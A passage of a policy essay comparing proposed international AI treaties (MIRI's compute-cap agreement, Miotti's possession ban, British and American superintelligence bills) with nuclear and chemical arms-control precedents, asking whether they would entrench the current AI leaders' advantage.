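Yeaw's complaint that a testing ban disadvantages the United States is odd, because the country has conducted 1,030 tests. The complaint depends on other countries having cheated, which remains unproven, so it is really about verification. If every country complies, the ban seems to favour the United States. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reported a consensus among specialists that full American tests would lead other countries to test too and give them a chance to catch up in nuclear knowledge. These specialists defend the ban for the same reason Ghose attacked it, which is that it preserves the American lead.

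### New bomb material and old

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, meaning plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The proposed fissile material cut-off treaty would forbid all states to make more of it for weapons. In 1993 the UN General Assembly asked for such a treaty and said it should be "non-discriminatory". Whether the treaty could be non-discriminatory depends on what happens to the material that states already have.

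Suppose one state has 900 kilograms of plutonium, its rival has 300, and a bomb takes 5 kilograms. A ban on new production would leave them with enough for 180 and 60 bombs for as long as it lasted. Without a treaty, if the rival made 50 kilograms a year and the leader 20, their stocks would be equal in twenty years. A treaty with the same production ban that also covered existing stocks would remove the lead, and might require both states to come down to 200 kilograms, or 40 bombs each.

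Pakistan has made this objection about India's lead since the 1990s. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, reported that Pakistan and many non-aligned countries wanted a treaty to cover existing stocks, while the five nuclear powers, Israel and India wanted to stop only future production. India had objected to the test ban because it left old advantages in place, but it took the opposite position on this treaty, where it had an advantage over Pakistan.

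In March 1995 a Canadian diplomat, Gerald Shannon, got the Conference on Disarmament to agree on a mandate to negotiate a production ban by leaving open whether it would also cover past production. Any delegation could raise that question once talks began. The Acronym Institute wrote that the mandate "fudged the issue", at a time when some governments wanted progress to show to the NPT conference that spring. The compromise only postponed the dispute until negotiations began. A committee met for a few weeks in 1998 and achieved nothing. In 2009 the Conference agreed on a programme of work that included the treaty, but Pakistan stopped it from going ahead. The Conference decides by consensus, so one state can block negotiations, and real ones have never begun. Supporters could take a text to the General Assembly, as Australia did with the test ban, but a treaty without Pakistan would not stop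 Pakistan's production.

Pakistan's case became both stronger and more complicated in 2008, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group allowed India to buy reactor fuel abroad although it had not joined the NPT. Pakistan argues that imported fuel frees India's own uranium for bombs. If so, India could produce bomb material faster and widen its lead, and an early ban on production would protect Pakistan. Pakistan's objection to the ban makes more sense as a complaint about the material India already holds, including several tonnes of plutonium from spent power-reactor fuel that it keeps outside international inspection. India describes this plutonium as fuel for future reactors, but it could also be used in weapons. Delay has also suited Pakistan, which brought new plutonium reactors into service while the talks were stuck.

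The states that want to leave old stocks out have a practical argument. Inspectors can watch enrichment and reprocessing plants for new production, but for old material they would depend on the owner's records, some from the 1940s. The American government's published plutonium accounts contain a discrepancy of more than two tonnes, enough for hundreds of bombs, and nobody has suggested that it is hiding the material. Even a treaty that covered only new production would bring inspectors into the nuclear powers' plants, which the NPT does not require.

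The treaty would, however, require little change from those powers. Ghose said in 1996 that they had stopped producing fissile material because there was already too much of it. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have all announced that they no longer make it for weapons. The treaty would make their existing practice a legal duty, while Pakistan would have to give up a programme it was still expanding.

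### When a ban on the next step is equal

The two disputes suggest that a ban on further steps affects states equally only if the steps already taken give little lasting advantage, or if the states that took them also reverse them. The Chemical Weapons Convention meets this condition because it required states to destroy the chemical weapons they had. A ban limited to new production of fissile material would not, because plutonium stays usable for thousands of years, but a treaty could fix this by also requiring states to give up their existing stocks.

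The inequality in the test ban is harder to fix. States that have tested cannot unlearn the results, so a treaty could only forbid uses of that knowledge, such as simulation, and compliance would be hard to verify. Past tests also lose some of their value as warheads age and the people who ran the tests retire, but that has taken decades. India's 1998 tests show that a state can also narrow the gap by testing before it agrees to the ban.

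## What the draft AI treaties forbid

India rejected the nuclear test ban because it stopped future explosions but let states keep the benefit of earlier ones. People drafting AI treaties also have to decide whether states may keep the benefit of earlier models, and they have made different choices. A treaty can forbid an outcome that nobody has reached, usually superintelligence, or an activity, such as training a model with more than a set number of FLOP. It can also forbid possession, so that nobody may keep or run a model above the limit, even one made before the treaty.

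The choice among these bans would matter little to a country that has no large models and cannot train one, but it would matter to the United States and China. A ban on superintelligence would take nothing from them at first, a ban on large training runs would stop them from training their next models, and a ban on possession would take away models that their companies already sell.

### Bans on superintelligence

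The best-known call for a ban on superintelligence is an open letter of October 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports that tens of thousands of people signed it. Miotti's September 2026 article, *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, lists among them Steve Bannon (a former adviser to Trump), Susan Rice (Barack Obama's national security adviser) and Mike Mullen (a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff). The signatories want the ban to last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep control of it, and until the public strongly supports doing so. The letter sets no limit on compute.

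According to a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, every state could in principle accept such a ban because none has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control. If that is right, the ban would work like a speed limit, and states that are behind could still catch up in any AI below the banned level.

Two national bills introduced in September 2026 define superintelligence, and each would also commit its government to seeking a ban abroad. The British bill came from ControlAI, the group Miotti leads, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes in its news article *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* that bills introduced in this way very rarely become law.

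ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by what it could do to the state. It means an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it could overpower, evade or disable the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Developing, deploying or operating one would be a crime, and the ban would bind the government as well as companies. The bill has no FLOP limit. Instead it lists four "precursor skills" that an AI system might exercise without meaningful human direction:

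- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into harmful acts
- acquiring money and other financial resources
- developing weapons and other dangerous technology.

Developers would have to take precautions, set by the Home Secretary, against materially improving a system's skills in any of these areas. The bill would also forbid work towards AI systems that carry out AI research largely by themselves.

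Under the bill, a company could keep running an existing model unless it already counted as superintelligence. Courts would order weights destroyed only after a conviction. But the rule on skills would favour whoever is ahead. It counts an improvement as material if it meaningfully increases that system's abilities. Read literally, it would bar a company from raising a weak model's hacking skills even to the level of a rival's existing model, while the rival could keep what it had. A treaty that copied this wording would put states in the same position.

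Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill on 23 September. Their announcement, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains or that could destroy or disempower humanity. An earlier summary from Sanders's Senate office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower bar, covering any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Some people would say that existing systems already meet that definition. If a court agreed, a ban on deploying superintelligence would force companies to withdraw products already on sale, so the choice of definition can determine whether the ban covers present models.

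The American bill would also pause development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It therefore combines a permanent ban on an outcome, superintelligence, with a temporary ban on an activity. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but the announcement mentions no duty to give up other existing models and no computing threshold in FLOP. The bill is unlikely to pass in the present Congress.

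The word "superintelligence" is a poor guide to what a ban would cover. Trump told the UN in September that American government documents would replace "artificial" with "super", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Under that usage, a treaty that banned "super intelligence" without defining it would ban all AI.

A ban on superintelligence formally treats all states equally and requires none of them to give up anything today. But even if the ban defined superintelligence carefully, the leading companies could keep training larger models until someone judged that the next one would meet the definition. Nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, so that judgement might come too late. Some drafters therefore add a limit on training.

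### A ban on large training runs

The most detailed draft came in November 2025 from Scher and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* begins with a ban on superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and successfully carrying out the destruction of humanity. It then sets limits on training that every party must observe:

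- Up to 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers must report the run beforehand, get approval and use only approved methods.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is forbidden.
- Post-training, meaning further training of a model that somebody has already trained, is forbidden above 10^23 FLOP.

Sixteen H100 chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, so hobbyists wouldn't reach that threshold by accident. The upper limit would affect companies at once. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B. The drafters describe their numbers as guesses, and they chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous system.

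Any training run that breaks the limits without authorisation legally counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors would therefore only have to count the operations used in training. They wouldn't have to prove what a developer intended, or show that a model would have been superintelligent, which nobody could do before the model existed.

The drafters cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need about 1.1 × 10^23 after two years, and the cap would allow runs nine times that size. The agreement therefore restricts research as well. MIRI's *Summary* lists restricted research, including work on more efficient AI chips, on training spread across many sites, and on general-purpose methods that would greatly raise a model's abilities or cut the compute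 it needs. Research on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis would stay legal.

An earlier version, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has the same FLOP limits but a wider ban on research. The ban covers any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that would make them more capable or efficient, as well as research into AI that doesn't use machine learning. Both versions restrict every party's researchers equally, but companies that have already found good methods and kept them secret would still know them, much as the nuclear powers kept the results of their tests.

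### Models that already exist

Under the MIRI agreement, owners of existing models may keep and run them. Any further training of a model made before the agreement took effect counts as post-training, so no single run may exceed 10^23 FLOP. An owner might try to get round this limit with a series of smaller runs, but each run above 10^22 FLOP would need approval.

The drafters counted between 50 and 100 models above the 10^24 FLOP limit in mid-2025. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models, starting with GPT-4, had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by that year. Under the limit, a state with none of those 30 models could train a new one with at most a tenth of the compute used for any of them. Better training methods would make up some of the difference, since 10^24 FLOP now produces a more capable model than it used to.

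This rule exists mainly because many of these models are open-weight, so people everywhere have copies and nobody could stop their use. But large-scale retraining needs many chips, which inspectors can watch. This reason doesn't apply to closed models, whose weights are secret. The agreement lets their owners keep them too, because its drafters want people to go on using today's AI, which they consider safe, and because policing use would be more intrusive than policing training. They accept that governments would also have to control use if someone trained a model that was dangerous merely to run.

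The older arms treaties that MIRI cites as precedents for its limits dealt with existing weapons in different ways. The Washington Naval Treaty set limits below what the naval powers already had, so they had to scrap ships. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 stopped the United States and the Soviet Union from testing nuclear devices of more than 150 kilotons underground, but neither had to give up larger warheads it had already tested. MIRI's cap resembles the naval limits because companies have already exceeded it, but its rule on existing models resembles the test treaty because owners keep what they made before the limit.

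### A ban on possession

Miotti wrote *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* in 2023, while at the AI company Conjecture. It also starts from a limit of 10^24 FLOP, but each state would have to prohibit "the civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above it. Anyone developing or using a system between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they were following safety rules. A separate clause would ban developing or using human-level general AI and superintelligence, regardless of the compute used.

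The draft exempts nobody and has no cut-off date. A company that had trained a model with 10^25 FLOP before the treaty would break the law by keeping it. It couldn't hand the model to a subsidiary abroad, because the draft also bans transfer. The obvious way to comply would be to delete the weights. MIRI doubts that states could enforce a ban on using open-weight models, since so many people have copies.

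Both drafts set a threshold of 10^24 operations, but Miotti counts operations on 32-bit numbers, while MIRI counts operations on 16-bit numbers, which are less precise and take less work. If one 32-bit operation counts as two 16-bit ones, a run of 6 × 10^23 operations in 32-bit would be legal under Miotti's treaty and illegal under MIRI's.

The two proposals would differ more once governments lowered the limit, which Miotti expects them to do as methods improve. Because his treaty bans possession, each reduction would make some existing models illegal, including models trained lawfully under the treaty. If the limit fell to 10^23, a state that had built a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP would have to give it up. Under MIRI's agreement, a lower limit would affect only later training, so states that trained early would keep their larger models.

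The table sets out the main provisions of the five texts.

| Text | Superintelligence | Training | Models that already exist | Treaties used as models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* | Banned, with human-level general AI | Banned above 10^24 FLOP, regulated from 10^21 | Possession and use banned above 10^24 FLOP | NPT and Chemical Weapons Convention |
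| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Banned | Banned above 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for post-training; approval needed above 10^22 | Owners may keep and run them | NPT for the preamble and Article I; several arms treaties for other parts |
| Open letter of October 2025 | Banned until its conditions are met | No limit | No rule | None |
| ControlAI's British bill | Banned | No FLOP limit; precautions against improving four skills; ban on automating AI research | Owners may keep them unless they count as superintelligence | None |
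| Sanders and Casar's American bill | Banned | Advanced development paused until federal rules exist | No announced duty to give them up | None |

### The NPT and the chemical convention as models

MIRI modelled the preamble and Article I of its draft treaty on the NPT, although critics of AI limits use the NPT as their main example of an unfair treaty. The drafters point to the NPT's near-universal membership and its invitation to share the benefits of the peaceful technology. Unlike the NPT, which divides states into two groups, their Article I forbids every party, including the United States and China, to build superintelligence. This is closer to the promise the NPT requires from states without nuclear weapons.

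The MIRI agreement sets the same training limits for all parties, so its prohibitions are formally equal, although the United States and China would have special powers in running it. Like the chemical convention, it treats states outside it differently, since only parties may own or operate the AI chips that could lead to superintelligence.

Like the NPT, the MIRI agreement sets a cut-off date for the things that holders may keep. The NPT's date, 1 January 1967, had already passed when states signed the treaty, so no state could rush to qualify. The MIRI agreement's date is the day it takes effect, which gives companies a reason to finish their largest models while governments are still negotiating. France and China similarly hurried to finish nuclear tests before the test ban. MIRI also expects governments to move towards its agreement in stages, starting with transparency and advance notice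 of large training runs and adding binding limits later. Owners could keep any model trained during the earlier stages.

If the Chemical Weapons Convention had followed the MIRI rule, it would have stopped states from making new nerve gas and from greatly improving old shells, but it would have let the United States and the Soviet Union keep and use their tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons. Few states without such weapons would have accepted that.

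MIRI could reply that the comparison is unfair because it doesn't consider today's models to be weapons. In its view, the target of the ban is superintelligence, which nobody has yet, and existing models are more like the chlorine that a waterworks may hold under the chemical convention. This is a good answer about danger. But a state that now trained its own model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, using 2025 methods, would be making something no more dangerous than the models the agreement lets others keep. The agreement would forbid it because inspectors can count operations more easily than they can measure danger. That is a sensible way to run a ban, but the burden falls on states that haven't yet built a large model.

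Of these drafts, only Miotti's 2023 treaty requires states to eliminate any banned items they already have, as the chemical convention does. But it leaves out the declared stocks, staged deadlines and supervised destruction that made the convention's requirement workable. States must report where their large concentrations of chips are, but not which models they have, and there is no timetable for deletion. The draft takes effect 60 days after the second state ratifies. For any state that joins later, it takes effect 30 days after that state ratifies, so, taken literally, the state would have about a month to remove every model above the limit from its territory. The draft's promises about sharing benefits and ending an AI arms race resemble the NPT's. They are general commitments to cooperate or negotiate in good faith, with no dates.

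Miotti now campaigns for a narrower ban, arguing that governments should prohibit superintelligence but leave alone other AI development for defence and economic competition. He rejects a global regulator and instead wants "a coalition of strong countries" to ban superintelligence at home and stop anyone else from building it, using deterrence and the West's control of chips. The leading states would find this easier to sign than his 2023 treaty, because they would not have to delete any models. The rule against superintelligence could still be the same for every country, but the West's control of chips is one of the advantages that make other countries suspect ladder-pulling.

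## What the AI leaders would have to give up

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention could weigh a stock of nerve agent, watch workers burn it and check that nothing was left. A treaty that made the AI leaders disarm would need something similar to inspect. The candidates are their models' weights, the chips and data centres that make and run the models, and the knowledge of how to make and run them. The convention required the chemical powers to give up their shells and factories, but not their chemists.

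### Who has what

Nearly all large models come from two countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. "Notable" models are those that the research group Epoch AI judged important, so the count includes some small ones. Training compute is more concentrated. The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models, according to a chart that the writer Dror Poleg made from Epoch's data up to August 2026.

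Chips are less evenly divided between the United States and China. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz and colleagues (2025) counted large systems individually and put the American share at about 75 percent and the Chinese share at about 15 percent in March 2025. Their count covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, though they could check the country shares against other data. Both estimates imply a much smaller American lead than the 16 to 1 that 80,000 Hours gives. Negotiations on a treaty that cut every state's stock by a percentage, or down to a ceiling, would start with a dispute over these figures.

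Counting data centres would also mislead the negotiators, because most data centres store files and run websites, and those built for AI vary enormously in size. The website that Cai and Guan use for their counts lists more data centres in Germany than in China, yet the whole European Union had less than half of China's AI capacity in the data that Pilz and colleagues collected. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

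| Asset | United States | China | Others | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models released | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5; Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong 1 each | 2025 | Stanford HAI |
| Capacity of known AI supercomputers (H100-equivalents) | 850,000 | 110,000 | European Union 50,000 | March 2025 | Pilz and colleagues |
| Share of AI computing capacity since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | October 2026 | Epoch AI |
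| Data centres of all kinds | over 4,438 | about 369 | Germany and Britain about 500 each; all of Africa about 260 | July 2026 | Cai and Guan |

These figures count chips by location, and the owners may be in other countries. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If a treaty made each state destroy part of the capacity on its territory, a small country could lose a data centre that an American company owns and rents to customers in Europe.

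Most states would have almost nothing to destroy. *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026) ranks states in three tiers, with the United States and China at the top and most of the world at the bottom, with hardly any computing capacity. The middle tier includes India, the members of the European Union and the Gulf monarchies, which have money and ambition but cannot make the most important parts themselves. A rule meant to make states equal would be awkward to apply to this tier. India's national computing programme, for example, has a budget of $1.25 billion. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, that would buy about 40,000 chips, while Stanford HAI estimates the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. An equal percentage cut would take away chips India had only just bought and leave the ratio between India and the leaders unchanged.

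### Model weights

A finished AI model seems the closest equivalent to a chemical or biological weapon, but it is very hard to take away. The largest models with publicly disclosed sizes have about a trillion weights. At one byte each, the weights take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Copying them costs almost nothing, so a company that deletes a model in front of inspectors proves only that one copy is gone.

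Computer scientists can prove that a particular machine is empty with a method called proof of secure erasure. The inspector sends the machine enough random data to fill its whole memory, then asks for a short summary that it can calculate only if it still holds all of the data. A correct answer means there was no room for anything else. Researchers devised the method for small devices, and a data centre would be much harder to test. Even a perfect test would not find a drive hidden in a safe. Syria showed that a state can also hide chemicals, but a state keeps only the shells it hides, whereas one hidden drive is enough to restore the entire model.

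Inspectors could check the use of a model more easily than its possession. Under MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they would monitor any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s. A treaty could require operators to declare what their chips are doing, and inspectors could rerun some of that work to see whether the results match. They would not match if a company declared a small legal model but ran a large banned one. Since serving millions of customers takes thousands of chips, a company could hardly sell a banned model in secret.

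A government or company could secretly keep using a model that it claimed to have deleted. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen can hold a one-terabyte model, and sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size could run the model slowly for a few users, and would be too small for inspectors to monitor under MIRI's proposal. MIRI's drafters think it is much harder to verify that an existing model is not doing dangerous work than that nobody is training a new one.

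A ban on using open-weight models would be hopeless, as MIRI's drafters accept. DeepSeek cannot recall V3 from everyone who has downloaded it. But of the AI leaders' assets, open-weight models least need to be equalised between states, because a state without an AI company can download the same model China has, though it would need to find the chips to run it.

A duty to delete would therefore fall mainly on closed models. According to Stanford HAI, developers released 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through an interface that lets customers send requests to the company's computers without receiving the weights. American companies depend heavily on such models, whereas DeepSeek and Alibaba in China have published many of theirs. If every company obeyed, the closed American models would disappear, but copies of the published Chinese ones would survive on other people's computers. So the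 rule could treat even the two leading countries unequally.

### Chips and data centres

Chips are much closer to a chemical stockpile, because nobody can copy them onto a drive. MIRI's draft gives each party 120 days to bring every cluster above the size limit into declared facilities and to submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. Parties must update the register at least every 90 days. A broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction, so that owners cannot hide chips by reporting them as broken.

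The drafters think data centres with 10,000 or more chips would probably be easy to find. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect that clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. Existing records would be an unreliable guide. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total capacity. As one sign of this smuggling, Epoch AI reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

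A treaty might still work despite the smuggling, because its inspectors could visit the buyers, which export officials have no right to do. China would also have more reason to declare smuggled chips if doing so made them legal. But a first declaration listing 660,000 more chips than American records show would be a bad start for a treaty between governments that already distrust each other.

A data centre, unlike nerve gas, also has ordinary uses, so a treaty could let its owner convert it. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared 97 weapons factories, by MIRI's count, and converted some to peaceful production instead of destroying them. A data centre could be converted quickly. Training a large model spreads one calculation over thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, while answering users' questions requires much less communication between them. If inspectors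 had the fast cables between chips replaced with slow ones, the chips could still run existing models but could not easily train new ones. But an owner who expelled the inspectors could put the fast cables back.

That possibility matters because a state that deleted its models but kept its chips could train replacements, much as a laboratory that destroyed its germ stocks but kept one vial could regrow them. Running at half their peak speed, 100,000 H100s would need about 28 hours to do as much arithmetic as OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120B. Real training takes longer because of failed runs and testing, but a company that still had its data, code and staff would need weeks or months to replace its model.

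Destroying AI chips would make the leaders' sacrifice hard to reverse. MIRI's drafters estimate that if countries dismantled their AI chips and the supply chain that makes them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against requiring this so that people could keep using today's AI. The same chips are also used for scientific calculations unrelated to chatbots.

A treaty could even out states' stocks of AI chips without destroying working machines. AI chips, unlike plutonium, typically last only a few years, so if states with few chips received more of the new ones, stocks would converge as the old chips wore out. MIRI's draft would allow its council to limit yearly production to replacements and modest growth, but it has no rule sending more of the new chips to states that have few. If production merely replaced each owner's old chips, the present shares would stay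 the same.

Any scheme would also need a start date that owners cannot exploit. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that continued through two years of negotiation, quarterly sales would grow about sixfold, and most of the stock to be levelled would have been sold during the talks. The Federal Reserve (2026), citing Epoch's projections to 2030, expects the United States to keep its lead while countries in Asia and the Middle East also expand.

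### Know-how

A ban on new AI research would leave each company with what its engineers already know about training models. Deleting the training data would achieve little, because much of it comes from the public internet and a company could collect it again. The ban could still stop further research if it were enforced. MIRI's drafters estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI. They argue that this small number makes a ban enforceable, since inspectors could interview these people and protect whistleblowers.

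Under a compute cap this knowledge would probably matter more than it does now, because no company could exceed the cap and the one that wasted the least compute would have the best model. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer weights, because the institute selected and cleaned its training data better. Those benchmarks don't cover everything people use a model for, and fewer weights doesn't mean proportionately less training compute.

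The leaders keep most of this knowledge secret. Developers published open-source training code for 4 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and withheld it for 80. But people do move, and the United States' advantage in talent is less secure than its advantage in chips. It still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but the number moving there has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, according to Stanford HAI. China's share of the 100 most cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024.

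A treaty could bring other states up to the leaders' level of knowledge by making the leaders publish their methods. MIRI's drafters would see that as self-defeating, because better methods weaken the cap. The drafters' own list of approved training techniques might safely spread a little knowledge if they let every party read it. Latecomers would be banned from doing the research they needed to rediscover the rest of what the leaders know.

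### Whether to demand deletion

There is a good argument for requiring the leaders to delete or lock away models above the cap, even if inspectors couldn't fully check compliance. A model normally loses its lead quickly. MIRI's drafters guess that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped without binding anyone else, the next developer would need a couple of years. Under a worldwide cap nobody could train a larger model, so today's best might stay the best until the cap ended or better methods closed the gap. The cap would therefore make the leaders' existing models more valuable, and deleting them would remove that gain.

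Old models could also help their owners build new ones within the rules. In a technique called distillation, developers train a smaller model on examples produced by a larger one. An owner that kept a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could use it to improve a model trained with 10^24, an advantage that a newcomer without a comparable model would lack. The inspectors MIRI proposes could refuse to approve distillation runs above 10^22 FLOP, but nobody would check smaller ones.

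The safety case for deletion depends on what the old models can do. MIRI judged that, as of August 2025, existing models didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by being used. Companies have released much stronger models since then, so a treaty signed in 2027 could not simply rely on that judgement. The drafters also warn that once a model can do a substantial part of AI research, limits on training are no longer enough and governments must control its use as well.

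However, deletion would destroy services that people pay for and depend on. Most of the loss would fall on rich countries. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI. In many poor countries only about 5 percent of people use AI, Ereli reports, compared with two-thirds or more in rich ones. This uneven loss alone doesn't make deletion unfair, because the rule is meant to reduce an uneven advantage. But the models belong to private companies, whereas chemical weapons belonged to armies. American law requires the government to compensate owners when it takes private property for public use, and the bill could be enormous.

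The verification problem is harder to answer. A secret copy gains a cheater nothing while all the owners openly keep their old models, but it becomes one of the best models in existence if the honest owners delete theirs. So a deletion rule that nobody can check would reward cheating, and it would favour the secretive governments that Nye worried about. If the old models are harmless, the world would run that risk, and lose the services they provide, purely for the sake of parity.

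Locking models away instead of deleting them would avoid part of this trouble. Owners would stop selling and running any model above the cap and leave its weights on sealed machines under inspection. Inspectors could plausibly verify that no large data centre was running the model, but they couldn't prove that every copy had been deleted. The leaders could recover the sealed models if the treaty collapsed, and other states would resent that, as they resented the American plan to keep 2 percent of its chemical weapons. But sealing might sacrifice less security than it appears to, since nobody could rule out hidden copies after a deletion.

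Chips are thus the only one of the three assets that a treaty could equalise in roughly the way the chemical convention equalised stockpiles, through declarations, deadlines and witnessed destruction. A treaty could also stop companies from using closed models on a large scale, but it could not confiscate every copy or control open-weight models. Know-how would stay where it is unless the leaders chose to share it. A former leader that had really given up its chips would still have better engineers than its neighbours, and perhaps a hidden copy of its model weights, but it would need years to rebuild the computing capacity to use them, whereas one that had given up only its weights could regain its lead within months.

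## A compute cap and a pause worked through with numbers

How far a limit on AI would make states equal depends on how high the drafters set it, whether owners may keep their old models, and how long it lasts. An invented example with three states shows the effect of each choice.

The leader, L, has a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That was close to the largest published estimate for any model in September 2025, and companies have probably trained bigger ones since. The follower, F, has a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, which is 500 times less than L used and about a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. The newcomer, N, has never trained a large model. The United States would be an L. F is more like a European or Gulf state with some money and a few good engineers than like China, whose best companies are much closer to the leaders.

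Suppose for the moment that training compute measures a model's ability, which it does only roughly.

### Four limits on the same three states

A cap of 10^27 FLOP stops nobody at first. L can still train a model with twice the compute of its best one, and F can increase its training compute a thousandfold. L will reach the cap first, and F and N can reach it too if they find the chips and the money. The cap works like an ordinary speed limit, so the charge of ladder-pulling has little force against it. It also does little for safety if a model trained with, say, 7 × 10^26 FLOP turns out to be dangerous, since the cap would allow it.

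Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP that also bans possession of anything larger, as *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposes, L loses its best model and falls to F's level on the first day. F keeps its model, which is exactly at the limit, and N may train one of the same size. L gives up far more than anyone else, as the states with large stockpiles did under the chemical convention. The three end up about as equal as a rule on models can make them, though L still has its chips and engineers.

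If states keep their old models under the same cap, as in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, L stays 500 times ahead. N can catch up with F, and then both have to stop. L gives up its next model, while F gives up the chance to build the model L already has. India made a similar complaint about the test ban.

L could also go on improving its old model a little. MIRI's draft allows further training runs of up to 10^23 FLOP, which is 10 percent of the compute F used to train its model but only 0.02 percent of what L used. In proportion this favours F, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute of the original training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) reports that very little extra training can teach a model to make good use of more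 computing time when it answers, which greatly improves its performance. L's old model might therefore keep getting better for some time.

A universal pause also lets owners keep their old models but stops all new frontier training. Its effect on F depends on what "frontier" means. If the pause forbids only models more capable than the best in the world, F and N may train until they match L, and the pause works like a high cap at L's present level. If it forbids each state to train anything more capable than it already has, F stays 500 times behind and N still has nothing. A pause on all runs above 10^24 FLOP would have the same effect as the low cap with old models kept, at least on the first day. A cap and a pause that limits ability would differ later, because only the cap lets developers get more out of each run by using better methods.

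### What F and N can download

F and N could also use models they didn't train, because MIRI's drafters would let people keep using open-weight models. L's real lead therefore depends on how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. 80,000 Hours estimates that the best Chinese models lag by six and a half months, which is a rough guide because many of those models are open-weight. The open-weight lag is longer if Chinese companies keep their very best models to themselves, and a good open-weight model from elsewhere would shorten it.

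To convert the lag from months into compute, suppose that before the limit L's companies were making their training runs four times larger each year, and that better methods were cutting the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. Together these amount to a twelvefold gain a year, so six and a half months is worth a factor of about four. The best open-weight model would then be about as good as one that L could train with 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP. L would be four times ahead of F and N instead of 500 times ahead of F.

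If that is roughly right, a cap that lets everyone keep old models is much milder than F's own training record suggests. However, nobody could lawfully train a replacement above the cap, so the best open-weight model published before the treaty took effect would remain the best for years. A company that saw the treaty coming would have a reason not to publish its last big model, since such models would soon become scarce.

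Open-weight models also change the conclusion about deletion. A ban on possessing any model above 10^24 FLOP would cover the copies that F and N had downloaded, so both would fall from 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP to 10^24, a 125-fold reduction. L would face a 500-fold reduction, but its engineers know how to get the most from a small training run. The rule closest to the chemical convention would take away N's best model, even though N never trained anything.

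### Better methods under a cap

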